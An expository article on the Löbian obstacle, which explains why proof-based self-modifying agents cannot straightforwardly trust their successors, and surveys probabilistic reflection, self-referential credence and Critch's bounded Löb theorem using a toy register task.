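# Probabilistic and bounded-confidence alternatives to proof when an agent trusts its successor

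## What stops an agent from proving that its successor is sound?

A self-modifying agent is a program that can rewrite its own code or build another program to carry on its work. Before doing either, the agent, called the predecessor, has to decide whether to give control to the new program, called the successor. The successor may be a separate program or an edited version of the predecessor. A bad handover is hard to reverse because the successor then makes the decisions, including the choice of its own successor.

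Mathematical proof is the most demanding basis for trusting a successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only on proof. They wanted these agents to "tile", meaning that an agent with a given property would not want to build or become an agent without it, so the property would pass to each successor. They found that the obvious design fails to tile because a theorem published by Martin Hugo Löb in 1955 prevents such an agent from approving even an exact copy of itself. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists it as one of two formal obstacles to recursive self-improvement, with probabilities as a partial way around it.

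### An agent that acts only on proof

In a toy task, an agent controls two registers, memory cells that each hold a whole number. It earns $20 if it writes two numbers that sum to 8 and have the product 12, loses $1,000 if it writes any other pair, and earns $0 if it leaves the registers untouched. The agent follows Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's rule, under which it takes an action only if it has a proof that the action reaches the goal or leaves the world undisturbed. The rule allows it to write 2 and 6 but not 3 and 5, since their product is 15.

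A proof is always carried out in some theory, which is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them by the rules of logic. The usual minimum here is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for counting, addition and multiplication and a principle of induction. PA is only about numbers, but sentences and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so they can be coded as numbers. Checking whether a given number codes a valid proof of a given sentence is a routine calculation, which PA can describe. So for any theory T with a mechanical list of axioms, there is a formula of arithmetic that means "some number codes a proof of S in T". Logicians call this formula the proof predicate and write it □S, with a subscript when the theory would otherwise be unclear.

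Now let the predecessor delegate. It reasons in a theory T, and it considers a successor that reasons in a theory T′, obeys the same rule and can write to the registers. The predecessor reads the successor's code and sees that nothing reaches the registers without a valid proof. So it can prove:

- For all x and y, if the successor writes x and y, then T′ proves that x and y sum to 8 and have the product 12.

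To approve the handover under its own rule, it has to prove something slightly different:

- For all x and y, if the successor writes x and y, then x and y sum to 8 and have the product 12.

The whole difficulty sits in the words "T′ proves that". To strike them out, the predecessor needs the principle that whatever T′ proves is true. It needs, for every sentence S, the claim □S → S, with the box read as provability in T′. That family of claims is the soundness schema for T′. (It has to be a family, one claim per sentence, because a theory of arithmetic has no formula that defines truth for all its own sentences.)

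In the register task, the predecessor can avoid appealing to its successor's soundness. It could build a successor that multiplies and adds the two numbers before it writes them, and could prove that the multiplication routine works. This is possible because the goal is a finite calculation on two given numbers. A goal such as "never lose $1,000, at any future time" cannot be checked this way, so the successor has to rely on proofs.

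The problem remains even without the unusual criterion "reach the goal or disturb nothing". In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) redesigned the agent to use expected utility. An untrusted component, the suggester, proposes an action along with a proof that the action does at least as well as a fixed fallback action. A verifier checks the proof, and if the proof fails, the agent takes the fallback. People who believe that T is sound can readily conclude that this agent never does worse than its fallback. The agent cannot make the same argument about a successor with the same design, because the argument assumes that T is sound.

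Nik Weaver identified the same difficulty in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). An agent can endorse one particular judgement of a second agent comparatively easily, but before handing over to it, the first agent must affirm every judgement that the second might ever make.

### Löb's theorem

The theorem answers a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel had built a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. Henkin asked, as *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) recounts, about sentences that assert their own provability. Löb's answer covers much more than those sentences:

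If T is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, and T proves □S → S, then T proves S.

In other words, a theory proves "if I prove S, then S is true" only for sentences that it proves anyway. The proof uses three facts about the proof predicate, all of which hold for PA and its extensions:

- (a) If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- (b) T proves that its proofs combine: from □(A → B) and □A follows □B.
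- (c) T proves fact (a) about itself: □A → □□A.

It also uses Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences, which gives a sentence L such that T proves L equivalent to "□L → S". Roughly, L means "if this sentence is provable, then S". Assume now that T proves □S → S. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → S), by the construction of L.
2. □(L → (□L → S)), from line 1 by fact (a).
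3. □L → □(□L → S), from line 2 by fact (b).
4. □L → (□□L → □S), from line 3 by fact (b) again.
5. □L → □□L, which is fact (c).
6. □L → □S, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → S, from line 6 and the assumption □S → S.
8. L, because line 7 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
9. □L, from line 8 by fact (a).
10. S, from lines 7 and 9.

The argument uses the assumption only at line 7, and it works whatever S says and whether or not S is true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where S is "0 = 1". Then □S → S amounts to "T proves no contradiction", and a theory that proves this about itself also proves that 0 = 1.

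In the register example, suppose that predecessor and successor both reason in PA, and the predecessor wants to rule out that the successor ever writes 1 and 1. Let S be the sentence "1 and 1 sum to 8 and have the product 12". The predecessor needs to prove □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it proves S. Since S contradicts basic arithmetic, a consistent PA proves neither. The corresponding claim for 2 and 6 is provable, but only because the predecessor can already prove that their sum and product are correct. So the predecessor can trust its copy only on pairs that it could have approved itself.

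Loosening the rule does not solve the problem. Suppose the agent may approve an action if the action is safe, or if the agent can prove that the action meets this same criterion. A chain of such proofs need not end in a proof of real safety. Write C for "this action meets the criterion". The second half of the criterion makes □C → C true by definition. The theory can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves C for every action, including 1 and 1. C is therefore one of Henkin's sentences, and the agent loses its $1,000 despite having a valid proof that its action meets the criterion.

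### Ever weaker successors

Suppose the successor uses a different theory, T′, and T proves the soundness schema for T′. If T′ contained all the axioms of T, and T could verify this, then every proof in T would also be a proof in T′. T would then prove its own soundness schema and, by Löb's theorem, every other sentence. So if T is consistent, T′ must lack something that T has. The Löbian obstacle, stated exactly, is that a proof-based agent can by this route approve only successors that reason in a strictly weaker theory.

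Fallenstein and Soares describe how an agent can trust a limited series of successors if each uses a weaker theory than the last. Let T₀ be ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), the standard foundation of mathematics. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ plus the soundness schema for T₁, and so on. All these theories are consistent if a common strengthening of set theory is. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the successor uses T₀ and can't approve another in this way.

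Starting at a higher level only delays the end of the countdown. Logicians can extend the levels past the finite numbers into the infinite ordinals, but an agent at the first infinite level must still choose a finite level for its successor, and the countdown begins there. Starting at a larger ordinal doesn't avoid this either, because every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

When a predecessor gives up one level of the chain, its successor also loses axioms it would need to settle some questions the predecessor could settle. The hydra game is an example. A player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut, and the player always wins. For each fixed height, PA proves that the player beats every hydra of that height, but it does not prove this for all heights at once. PA plus its soundness schema does, because the schema licenses the step from "for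 every height there is a proof" to "for every height it is true".

Agents also cannot supply the missing proof by proving each other consistent in a circle. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) points out that if T proves that T′ is consistent, T′ proves the same of T″, and T″ proves it of T, then T can chain these proofs into a proof of its own consistency. Fallenstein and Soares found that the same obstacle stops an earlier design, the Gödel machine, which is Jürgen Schmidhuber's program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful.

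Adding the missing axiom, so that the agent trusts its own later proofs, leads to a different failure. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an agent whose goal is that a certain button gets pressed, at any time. The agent reasons that if it waits, next turn it will be the same agent and will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. Because it trusts that proof, it concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases and that it can safely wait. It reasons the same way every turn and never presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot complete this reasoning, so it presses the button now. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the task as walking a narrow line between too little trust and trust without reason.

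### Why the predecessor cannot just simulate the successor

If general trust is so hard to establish, the predecessor might instead try to work out what the successor will do. In the register task, it could run the successor's program in a sandbox, see it write 2 and 6, check their sum and product, and approve the successor.

An agent could check its successor by simulating it in full, but simulating a program takes about as much computation as running it. A predecessor that can do this for every situation the successor will meet can already work out the successor's answers, so it gains no ability from the handover. A simulation also covers only the inputs that the predecessor thought to test. The successor will later meet observations that nobody foresaw, and may build successors of its own.

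Under the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, a predecessor must be able to trust a successor whose particular actions it cannot predict. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they ran it because they had good reason to believe that it searched effectively for winning moves. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a driver who plans a route through a new city without planning each step, and leaves the rest to a later self.

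The formal work turns the principle into a syntactic rule that the successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers. The predecessor may prove that a property holds for every pair the successor writes, but it may not rely on the successor writing 2 and 6. This rule is why the soundness schema is needed. A claim about all the actions a reasoner might take, made without examining any of them individually, has to rest on a claim about how it reasons.

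### Two proof-based repairs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to keep relying on proof through an endless line of successors. Both are consistent, but neither was a serious proposal for what a real agent should believe.

The first repair is an infinite sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂, ..., in which each theory proves the soundness schema for the next. The naive version, in which all the theories have the same form, fails because U₀ can prove that any proof in U₀ becomes a proof in U₁ when every index goes up by one. U₀ can then derive its own soundness from that of U₁, so by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

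The fix adds a condition to the crucial axiom. In place of "whatever U₁ proves is true", U₀ now has "if the number 0 does not code a proof of a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), then whatever U₁ proves is true". U₁ has the same axiom about U₂, with the number 1 in the condition, and so on. If ZF is consistent, each theory can prove its own condition by calculation and then use the axiom. But no theory in the sequence can prove that every condition holds, since that would prove that ZF is consistent. The argument that shifted all the indices at once needed that proof, so it no longer works.

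The drawback is a false belief. In U₀, assuming that all the guards hold brings back the index shift, which leads to the contradiction. U₀ therefore proves that at least one guard fails, which means that some number codes a contradiction in ZF. Nearly every mathematician thinks this is wrong. An agent that reasons in U₀ can prove that a program searching for such a contradiction will eventually halt, and it will accept a plan whose benefit comes when the program halts.

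A cleverer construction could not avoid the falsehood. Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved a theorem, which Łełyk and Walsh take as their starting point, that no endless sequence of theories that a computer can list has each member both 2-consistent (roughly, free of false theorems up to a certain logical complexity) and able to prove the 2-consistency of the next. The full soundness schema, in the version with number variables, implies 2-consistency. Any such sequence in which each theory proves the whole schema for the next must therefore contain a theory that proves something false. The first theory must already do so, because if all its theorems were true, the second theory would be sound, which would make the third sound, and so on.

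An agent can avoid the problem by proving less about its successor. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes a construction from a December 2013 workshop, joint work with Paul Christiano. It keeps the guards, but the guarded statement is only that the next theory is consistent. The theories are sound, and beyond some point in the sequence they stop losing strength by the standard measure. Consistency is enough for goals of the form "at every time t, a checkable condition holds". If such a claim were false, the condition would fail at some time t, a routine calculation would show this, and any theory that had proved the claim would be inconsistent. So the predecessor may believe its successor's proof that it will never lose $1,000. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world". Consistency alone does not guarantee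 the truth of a proved claim with a different form, such as that the $20 will arrive some day.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's second repair, parametric polymorphism, lets a predecessor and its successor use the same theory. They add a symbol κ to the language of arithmetic, which stands for a natural number whose value the theory has no information about. Under the new axioms, if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a sentence S, then S is true with κ replaced throughout by κ − 1. The predecessor can therefore trust its successor's proofs, but each use of that trust lowers κ by 1.

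This theory is consistent. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially, so the ordinary natural numbers satisfy the theory. If they satisfy it when κ is n, then everything it proves is true when κ is n. That is all the axioms require when κ is n + 1, so the numbers satisfy the theory in that case too. By induction, κ can be any natural number.

An agent with this theory aims for safety over the next κ steps. When its successor proves an action safe for κ steps, the predecessor can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps if κ is positive, so it can approve a successor just like itself. People outside the system know that κ could be a billion, but the agent does not. In the register task, it can prove that its line of successors will avoid the $1,000 loss for κ steps, but it cannot turn this into a guarantee for even one step, because its theory does not rule out that κ is 0. It is unclear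 what κ would mean to an agent that really held these beliefs.

### Credence and error rate

After these results, some researchers turned to grounds weaker than proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper already includes an unfinished attempt at agents that use probabilities, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *seeking collaborators* reports having "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling" because probabilistic results look strong enough. "Less than proof" can mean two quite different quantities.

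Credence is a particular reasoner's degree of belief in a particular claim, measured between 0 and 1. The claim can be mathematical. For example, an agent that has not worked out the trillionth digit of π can sensibly give credence 0.1 to its being a 7. A predecessor might give credence 0.99 to "this successor will write a winning pair". How far that credence can be trusted depends on how good the predecessor's credences are, which is itself a question about the soundness of its reasoning.

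The other is an error rate: how often a test would give the wrong verdict over repeated sampling. It belongs to the test. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, supply a clean case. They consider a gate that flips coins and then accepts or rejects a proposed update, and they require that for every update, good or bad, the verdict be wrong with probability at most 1/3. The update stays fixed and only the coins vary, so the 1/3 expresses nobody's opinion of the update. (They prove that no such gate can exist if it must always halt and must handle every possible program. An ordinary program could run through all the coin sequences and take the majority verdict, which would always be right, and a candidate that consults this verdict and does the opposite would then defeat it.)

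People most often confuse the two when they interpret the figure of 95%. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples, but that doesn't mean anyone should be 95% sure that a particular interval contains it. For example, a procedure could roll a twenty-sided die, report an empty interval on a 20, and report the interval from minus infinity to infinity on anything else. This procedure captures the true value exactly 95% of the time, yet anyone who sees the reported interval knows for certain whether it contains the true value, so their credence is 0 or 1.

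How confident an agent should be in a successor that passes a test depends on the share of candidates that are good, as well as on the test's error rates. Suppose that a test at the 95% confidence level passes 5% of bad successors and 80% of good ones, and that 100 of 1,000 candidates are good. The test passes 80 good successors and 45 bad ones, so the agent's credence that a successor that passed is good should be 80 out of 125, or 64%. If only 10 of the 1,000 are good, the same test passes 8 good successors and about 50 bad ones, and the credence should drop to about 14%.

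The stakes in the register task make the confusion expensive. Suppose a good successor earns the $20, a bad one loses the $1,000, and the predecessor cares only about the average result. The predecessor then needs a credence above 1,000/1,020, or about 98%, before a handover beats leaving the registers alone. If it mistook the test's 95% for a credence, it would expect to lose $31 per handover. With 100 good candidates in 1,000, the actual average loss from successors that pass this test is $347.

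## Can an agent assign accurate probabilities to its own probabilities?

A predecessor that accepts high credence instead of proof still has to make a general claim about its successor. It needs something like "the successor's credences are good ones" in place of "whatever the successor proves is true". When the successor is a copy, the claim is about credences just like the predecessor's own, so the predecessor must at least be able to hold beliefs about its own beliefs without contradiction. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that this is possible if the agent knows its credences to within any margin, however small, but not exactly. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* presented the result as a loophole in a theorem about truth that Alfred Tarski published in 1936.

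### Tarski's theorem and the liar

By Tarski's theorem, no consistent theory that can express basic arithmetic has a predicate that picks out its own true sentences. Suppose a theory had such a predicate, True, and could prove that True('S') is equivalent to S for every sentence S, where 'S' is the number that codes S. Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences, which the proof of Löb's theorem also uses, gives a sentence G that the theory proves equivalent to "not True('G')". G is the liar sentence, a formal version of "this sentence is not true". Since the theory also proves that True('G') is equivalent to G, it proves that True('G') is equivalent to "not True('G')", which is a contradiction.

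The usual response is to define truth for one language in a second, richer language. This does little to help an agent that wants to reason about all its own beliefs, because the definition doesn't cover what the agent says in the richer language. Another response lets some sentences be neither true nor false. Christiano and colleagues found this unsatisfying because such theories don't limit how many sentences are undefined, and many ordinary self-referential claims end up undefined along with the paradoxes. *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025) proposes applying Tarski's equivalence only to meaningful sentences and reasoning about truth in intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every meaningful sentence is definitely true or false. Christiano and colleagues kept classical logic and replaced the truth predicate with a credence.

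### Coherent credences

We can add a symbol P for the agent's credence to the language of a consistent theory T, such as PA. Sentences can then contain expressions such as P('S') < 0.3, where S may itself contain P. The number c(S) is the credence the agent actually has in S, and P('S') is the agent's own name for that number. The question is how well the two can match.

Christiano and colleagues require c to be coherent. In the form used by Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, this means:

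- c(S) is never negative.
- If T proves S, then c(S) = 1.
- If T proves that S and R are not both true, then c(S or R) = c(S) + c(R).

It follows that sentences which T proves equivalent get the same credence, and that c(S) = c(S and R) + c(S and not R). We can picture a coherent c as assigning weights that add up to 1 to complete stories. Each story is consistent with T and makes every sentence of the language either true or false, and c(S) is the total weight of the stories in which S is true.

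A coherent agent cannot give credence 0.1 to the trillionth digit of π being a 7, because PA proves what that digit is. It can be unsure only about sentences that T neither proves nor refutes, such as reports about the outside world. The theorem is therefore about an idealised reasoner with unlimited time.

### Why exact self-knowledge fails

The obvious demand on an agent's self-knowledge is that, for every sentence S and every threshold r:

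- if c(S) ≥ r, then c(P('S') ≥ r) = 1, and
- if c(S) < r, then c(P('S') < r) = 1.

Let W be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "P('W') < 0.3". W means "the agent's credence in this sentence is below 30%". Equivalent sentences get the same credence, so c(W) equals c(P('W') < 0.3). If c(W) is below 0.3, the agent is certain of this and therefore certain of W, so c(W) = 1. If c(W) is 0.3 or more, the agent is certain of this and therefore certain that W is false, so c(W) = 0. Both cases are contradictory, so no coherent agent meets the demand.

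*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) argues against banning sentences like W, because the ban would also limit our ability to generalise about credences. "Annie is certain that Billy has some credence strictly between 0 and 1" generalises over all of Billy's credences, and any language that can express it, along with arithmetic, can also express W. A predecessor that cannot predict its successor's particular beliefs has to make general claims of this kind. Self-reference also arises in ordinary situations. In Campbell-Moore's thesis, Alice has an insecure boss who will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. She cannot fake this, so she gets the promotion exactly when her credence that she will get it is below 1/2.

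### Self-knowledge within a margin

The probabilistic reflection principle weakens the demand slightly. For every sentence S and all rational numbers a and b:

- if a < c(S) < b, then c(a < P('S') < b) = 1.

The agent is now certain that its credence lies in any open interval that actually contains it, however narrow. The principle also works in reverse, so if the agent gives any positive credence to a ≤ P('S') ≤ b, then c(S) lies between a and b, inclusive.

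W no longer causes a contradiction. As before, c(W) < 0.3 would make the agent certain of W, and c(W) > 0.3 would make it certain that W is false, so c(W) must be 0.3. No open interval that ends at 0.3 contains 0.3, so the principle does not require the agent to know whether P('W') is below 0.3. The agent is certain that P('W') lies between any number below 0.3 and any number above it, such as 0.2999 and 0.3001. W is true exactly when P('W') is below 0.3, so the agent's credence that P('W') is below 0.3 is also 0.3. It gives the remaining 0.7 to P('W') being exactly 0.3 or very slightly above.

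A variation on W shows that this leaves the agent with a false belief about itself. Let E be equivalent to "P('E') < 1". If c(E) were below 1, the agent would be certain that it was, and so certain of E, which is a contradiction. Hence c(E) = 1, and the agent is also certain that its probability for E is below 1. This belief is false, but only by an infinitesimal amount, since the agent is also certain that P('E') exceeds 0.99, 0.999 and so on.

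The agent is therefore certain that 1 − P('E') is at least 1/n for some whole number n, yet it gives credence 0 to this for each particular n. Campbell-Moore, who credits Hannes Leitgeb with the point, notes that this badly violates the Gaifman condition. Under that condition, the credence that some number has a property must equal the limit, as n grows, of the credence that one of the numbers up to n has it. An agent with similar credences about a button would be in a situation close to the procrastination paradox, certain that someone will press it some day but also certain, for each particular day, that nobody will have pressed it by then.

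### Why such credences exist

Christiano and colleagues used a fixed-point argument to prove that some c satisfies the principle for all sentences at once.

The space consists of all coherent assignments. An assignment gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1, so it is a point in an infinite-dimensional cube with one dimension per sentence. The set of coherent assignments is not empty, because T is consistent and one can assign probability 1 to a single complete, consistent extension of T. The set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two coherent assignments is coherent. It is also compact (the infinite-dimensional counterpart of closed and bounded) by Tychonoff's theorem.

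The map sends each assignment c to the set of its accurate describers. A coherent assignment d is an accurate describer of c if d gives credence 1 to "a < P('S') < b" whenever c(S) lies strictly between a and b. This means d must describe c's credences correctly, but its own credences may otherwise differ from c's. Every c has at least one accurate describer, which can be built by taking any model of T, interpreting the symbol P as c, and giving credence 1 to every sentence true in the resulting model and 0 to all others. An assignment that is its own accurate describer satisfies the reflection principle.

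The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such an assignment if each set of describers is non-empty and convex and the graph of the map is closed. A closed graph means that if assignments c₁, c₂, ... approach c, and their describers d₁, d₂, ... approach d, then d accurately describes c. If c(S) lies strictly between a and b, then from some point on, so do c₁(S), c₂(S), .... Their describers are therefore certain that the probability of S lies in that interval, and so is d. This argument fails for intervals that include their endpoints, because c(S) could equal a while every number in the sequence is slightly less than a.

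A graph can show how the argument works for W alone. The horizontal axis is c(W), and the vertical axis is the credence that an accurate describer of c can have in W. The graph has height 1 to the left of 0.3, where the describer is certain of W, and height 0 to the right. At exactly 0.3 a describer can have any credence in W, so a vertical segment joins the two levels and crosses the diagonal at 0.3. If describers had to be exact, the segment would shrink to a single point at height 0, and the graph would never meet the diagonal.

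The proof does not show how to find a fixed point, and there can be several. Campbell-Moore's thesis has a second example, a yoga student who can do a handstand exactly when her credence that she can is at least 1/2. Reflection allows her to be certain either that she can or that she can't. An agent would face the same choice about a successor that works only if the agent trusts it, and reflection doesn't settle it.

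### Definability and computation

A reader of the 2013 draft objected that it never defined c within the language. The draft adds a symbol to the language, and the theorem guarantees that some function fits it, but no formula specifies which function. Perhaps the real definition had moved to an outside language, as in the usual response to Tarski. The reader also suspected that the result was trivial, because an assignment of 0s and 1s would satisfy it. The authors answered this second objection by correcting a misprint. The draft stated the theorem only for sentences without P, but the proof also covered sentences with P, and one of these, W, rules out an assignment of 0s and 1s.

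Christiano raised the open question of whether a formula of the original language could define an assignment that is reflective about that same formula. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a 2015 report on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, shows that one can. The formula describes a procedure that first searches for a proof in T that the procedure's outputs will not follow some particular pattern. If it finds one, it produces exactly that pattern. A consistent T therefore has no such proof, so T cannot rule out any pattern of outputs. This leaves enough freedom for Kakutani's theorem to apply, and the procedure goes on to output a reflective assignment. However, T can then prove very little about the assignment beyond what holds of any coherent one, which makes the assignment less useful for self-modifying agents.

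That procedure also needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops. No ordinary program can replace it, for a reason unrelated to self-reference. If a program could compute c(S) to any precision for a coherent c, we could run it on S until its estimate excluded either 0 or 1. If T proves S, the estimate can only exclude 0, and if T refutes S, it can only exclude 1. This would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do for a theory like PA.

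Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, treat this as part of a wider trade-off between rich languages and usable probabilities. If probabilities over arithmetic satisfy the Gaifman condition, they give every arithmetical truth probability 1. A formula that defined them would then define truth, so by Tarski's theorem no such formula exists. Mercier and colleagues found that a weaker system, based on provability, allows definable probabilities but still no computable ones. The odd beliefs about E therefore come with definability, and even a system that accepts them has probabilities that no program can compute. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents a computable algorithm by giving up coherence at every finite stage, and the algorithm's credences in sentences like W converge on the threshold.

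### What self-knowledge is worth to a predecessor

The loss of exactness matters least. In the register task, a predecessor can still tell whether its credence is high enough for a handover, unless that credence exactly equals the threshold. Christiano compared the limitation to programming, where he never relies on exact comparisons between floating-point numbers.

A more serious problem is that the agent cannot believe the reflection principle about itself. The principle states that whenever the agent's credence in a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does. The agent is already certain that its credence in E is below 1. But by the principle, a credence below 1 would make the agent certain of "P('E') < 1", and so certain of E, which would put its credence in E at 1. An agent that also knows its credences are coherent therefore gives the principle credence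 0, even though it satisfies the principle.

Under the Vingean principle, a predecessor needs the general statement. A weaker requirement avoids this particular failure. The agent's credences about its own credence need only be right on average, so errors may cancel. Another fixed-point argument yields probability assignments that meet this requirement and assign probability 1 to the statement that they meet it. But the requirement still allows an agent with credence 0.5 in W to think it equally likely that its credence in W is 0.1 or 0.9.

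Even perfect self-knowledge would not show that an agent's credences are accurate. The existence proof works for every consistent T, including false ones. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA stays consistent when one adds the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", so some reflective assignment gives that falsehood probability 1. T could also include an axiom about the outside world, for example that the successor will write 2 and 6. The resulting agent is certain of this, knows its own credence to within any margin, and loses $1,000 if the successor writes 1 and 1. Reflection tells an agent what its own credences are, but a predecessor also needs evidence that those credences track what the successor will do.

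### Rival accounts

Other writers keep exact introspection, or the Gaifman condition, and give up something else. Michael Caie used a sentence like W to argue that rationality does not require coherence. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement about such a sentence, which would leave a predecessor with no number to weigh against the $1,000.

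Campbell-Moore adapts Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth. The construction starts with a set of possible worlds and the probabilities that the agent at each world assigns to them. It then evaluates sentences in stages, beginning with those that mention neither truth nor probability. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, and a sentence S is so far true in one, false in another and undecided in the third. S then has a range of probabilities from 1/3 to 2/3, so at the next stage "S has probability at least 0.3" is true, "S has probability at least 0.7" is false, and "S has probability at least 0.5" is undecided. Later stages never reverse a verdict, and eventually they add no new ones. If the process starts with no verdicts, W is never decided, and its range is 0 to 1.

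On this account ordinary sentences still get a single probability, and a version of the Gaifman condition for ranges holds if the measures on worlds are countably additive (if they add up correctly over infinite sequences of separate cases). Introspection also holds when it is stated with a truth predicate, so that if it is *true* that S has probability at least r, the agent is certain that it does. W does not produce a contradiction, because the truth predicate applies neither to the claim about W's probability nor to its negation. However, the problem sentences no longer have classical probabilities. The lower end of the range for "the liar is true or it is not" is 0, although the sentence is a logical truth. An agent that acted on these ranges would have no guidance in Alice's position, but it would have ordinary credences almost everywhere else.

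In *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) keep classical logic and a single probability for every sentence. They ask which general laws an agent could adopt as axioms about its own probabilities. ("Type-free" means that the probability symbol applies to sentences that contain it.) Their basic system has the usual laws of finitely additive probability and a rule that if the system proves S, it may conclude that S has probability 1. All its theorems are true under an interpretation in the ordinary natural numbers. But adding the introspection axiom "if S has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that S has probability 1" makes the system inconsistent. The rule makes an agent certain of its axioms, so the agent would have to be certain of this general principle. The principle might still hold of an agent that was not certain of it, much as the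 weaker reflection principle holds of Christiano and colleagues' agent.

Their other system adds the Gaifman condition. It is consistent, but it proves that some natural number has a certain property while also proving, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the number lacks that property. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as a contradiction and recommend the basic system.

Cieśliński and colleagues show that no consistent extension of that basic system proves "everything this system proves has probability 1". Suppose one did, and let D be equivalent to the denial of "if this system proves D, then D has probability 1". The system then refutes D, so by its rule D has probability 0, and it can prove that it does not prove D. Proving that some sentence is unprovable amounts to proving the system's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The result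 concerns probability 1. For credence above a threshold such as 0.9, the proof of Löb's theorem fails, since two premises at 0.9 guarantee only 0.8 for their conclusion.

An agent's trust in its later self has a similar limit. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational agent should defer to its future credences. On the supposition that tomorrow's credence in S will be 0.7, today's credence in S should be 0.7. Let λ be equivalent to "tomorrow's credence in λ is below 1". On the supposition that tomorrow's credence in λ will be 1, deference requires credence 1 in λ, but the supposition makes λ false. The agent must therefore give the supposition credence 0, which makes it certain of λ today. By the system's rule, it is also certain that its credence in λ is 1. If it were sure that tomorrow's credences would equal today's, it would be sure that tomorrow's credence in λ will be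 1, which it has already ruled out. So in this system, an agent that defers to its later credences cannot be certain that they will match its present ones, even when they will. Likewise, a predecessor that defers to an exact copy of itself cannot be certain that the copy is exact.

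## Does Löb's theorem still bind an agent that accepts high probability?

An agent can accept less than a full guarantee about its successor by considering only proofs short enough for a real machine to find, or by settling for high credence instead of proof. Löb's theorem has a version for short proofs, so limited resources alone do not remove the obstacle to trusting a successor. The theorem has no general version for high credence, so settling for high credence removes one obstacle to trust, but the agent still needs grounds for trusting its successor.

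### Proofs of limited length

The box in Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length, and no computer can search them all. Suppose the successor acts only on proofs of at most k characters, and let □ₖS mean "S has a proof of at most k characters". For any particular S and k, PA does prove □ₖS → S. There are only finitely many strings of at most k characters. If one of them is a proof of S, then PA proves S, and the implication follows. If none is, PA can prove that □ₖS is false by a finite check of the strings, and the implication again follows.

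A predecessor that reasons this way has to inspect every proof its successor might find, which defeats the purpose of the handover. It needs a single argument that covers every k, and here the obstacle returns, as Critch (2016) showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be the length up to which the agent trusts proofs of p(k). Critch's theorem is:

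If T proves "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)", and f grows fast enough, then there is a number m such that T proves "for every k above m, p(k)".

The growth condition is weak. A proof about a particular k must include k itself, which takes about log k characters, so f must grow faster than that. f must also allow for the extra length T needs to prove that a given proof exists. Critch expects this extra length to be at most proportional to the length of the original proof in practical theorem provers. If so, a limit of √k characters is enough.

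To apply this to the register task, list all pairs of whole numbers in some fixed order, and let p(k) be "pair number k wins", meaning that its numbers sum to 8 and have the product 12. PA can prove that if there is a proof of at most 1,000 characters that pair number 1,000 wins, then the pair wins. It can prove the same for pair 1,001, and so on. But if PA proved the general statement for all k, it would also prove that every pair beyond some point in the list wins. Only 2 and 6, in either order, win, so PA cannot prove the general statement if it is consistent.

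Critch's proof follows Löb's while keeping track of proof lengths. The self-referential formula now means "if this formula has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows faster than log k but more slowly than f. Each step makes the proofs longer, but for large k the total still fits within f(k). This gives a single proof of the formula for all large k. That proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters, so the total is less than g(k) when k is large. The formula therefore has a proof within the g(k) limit, and p(k) follows.

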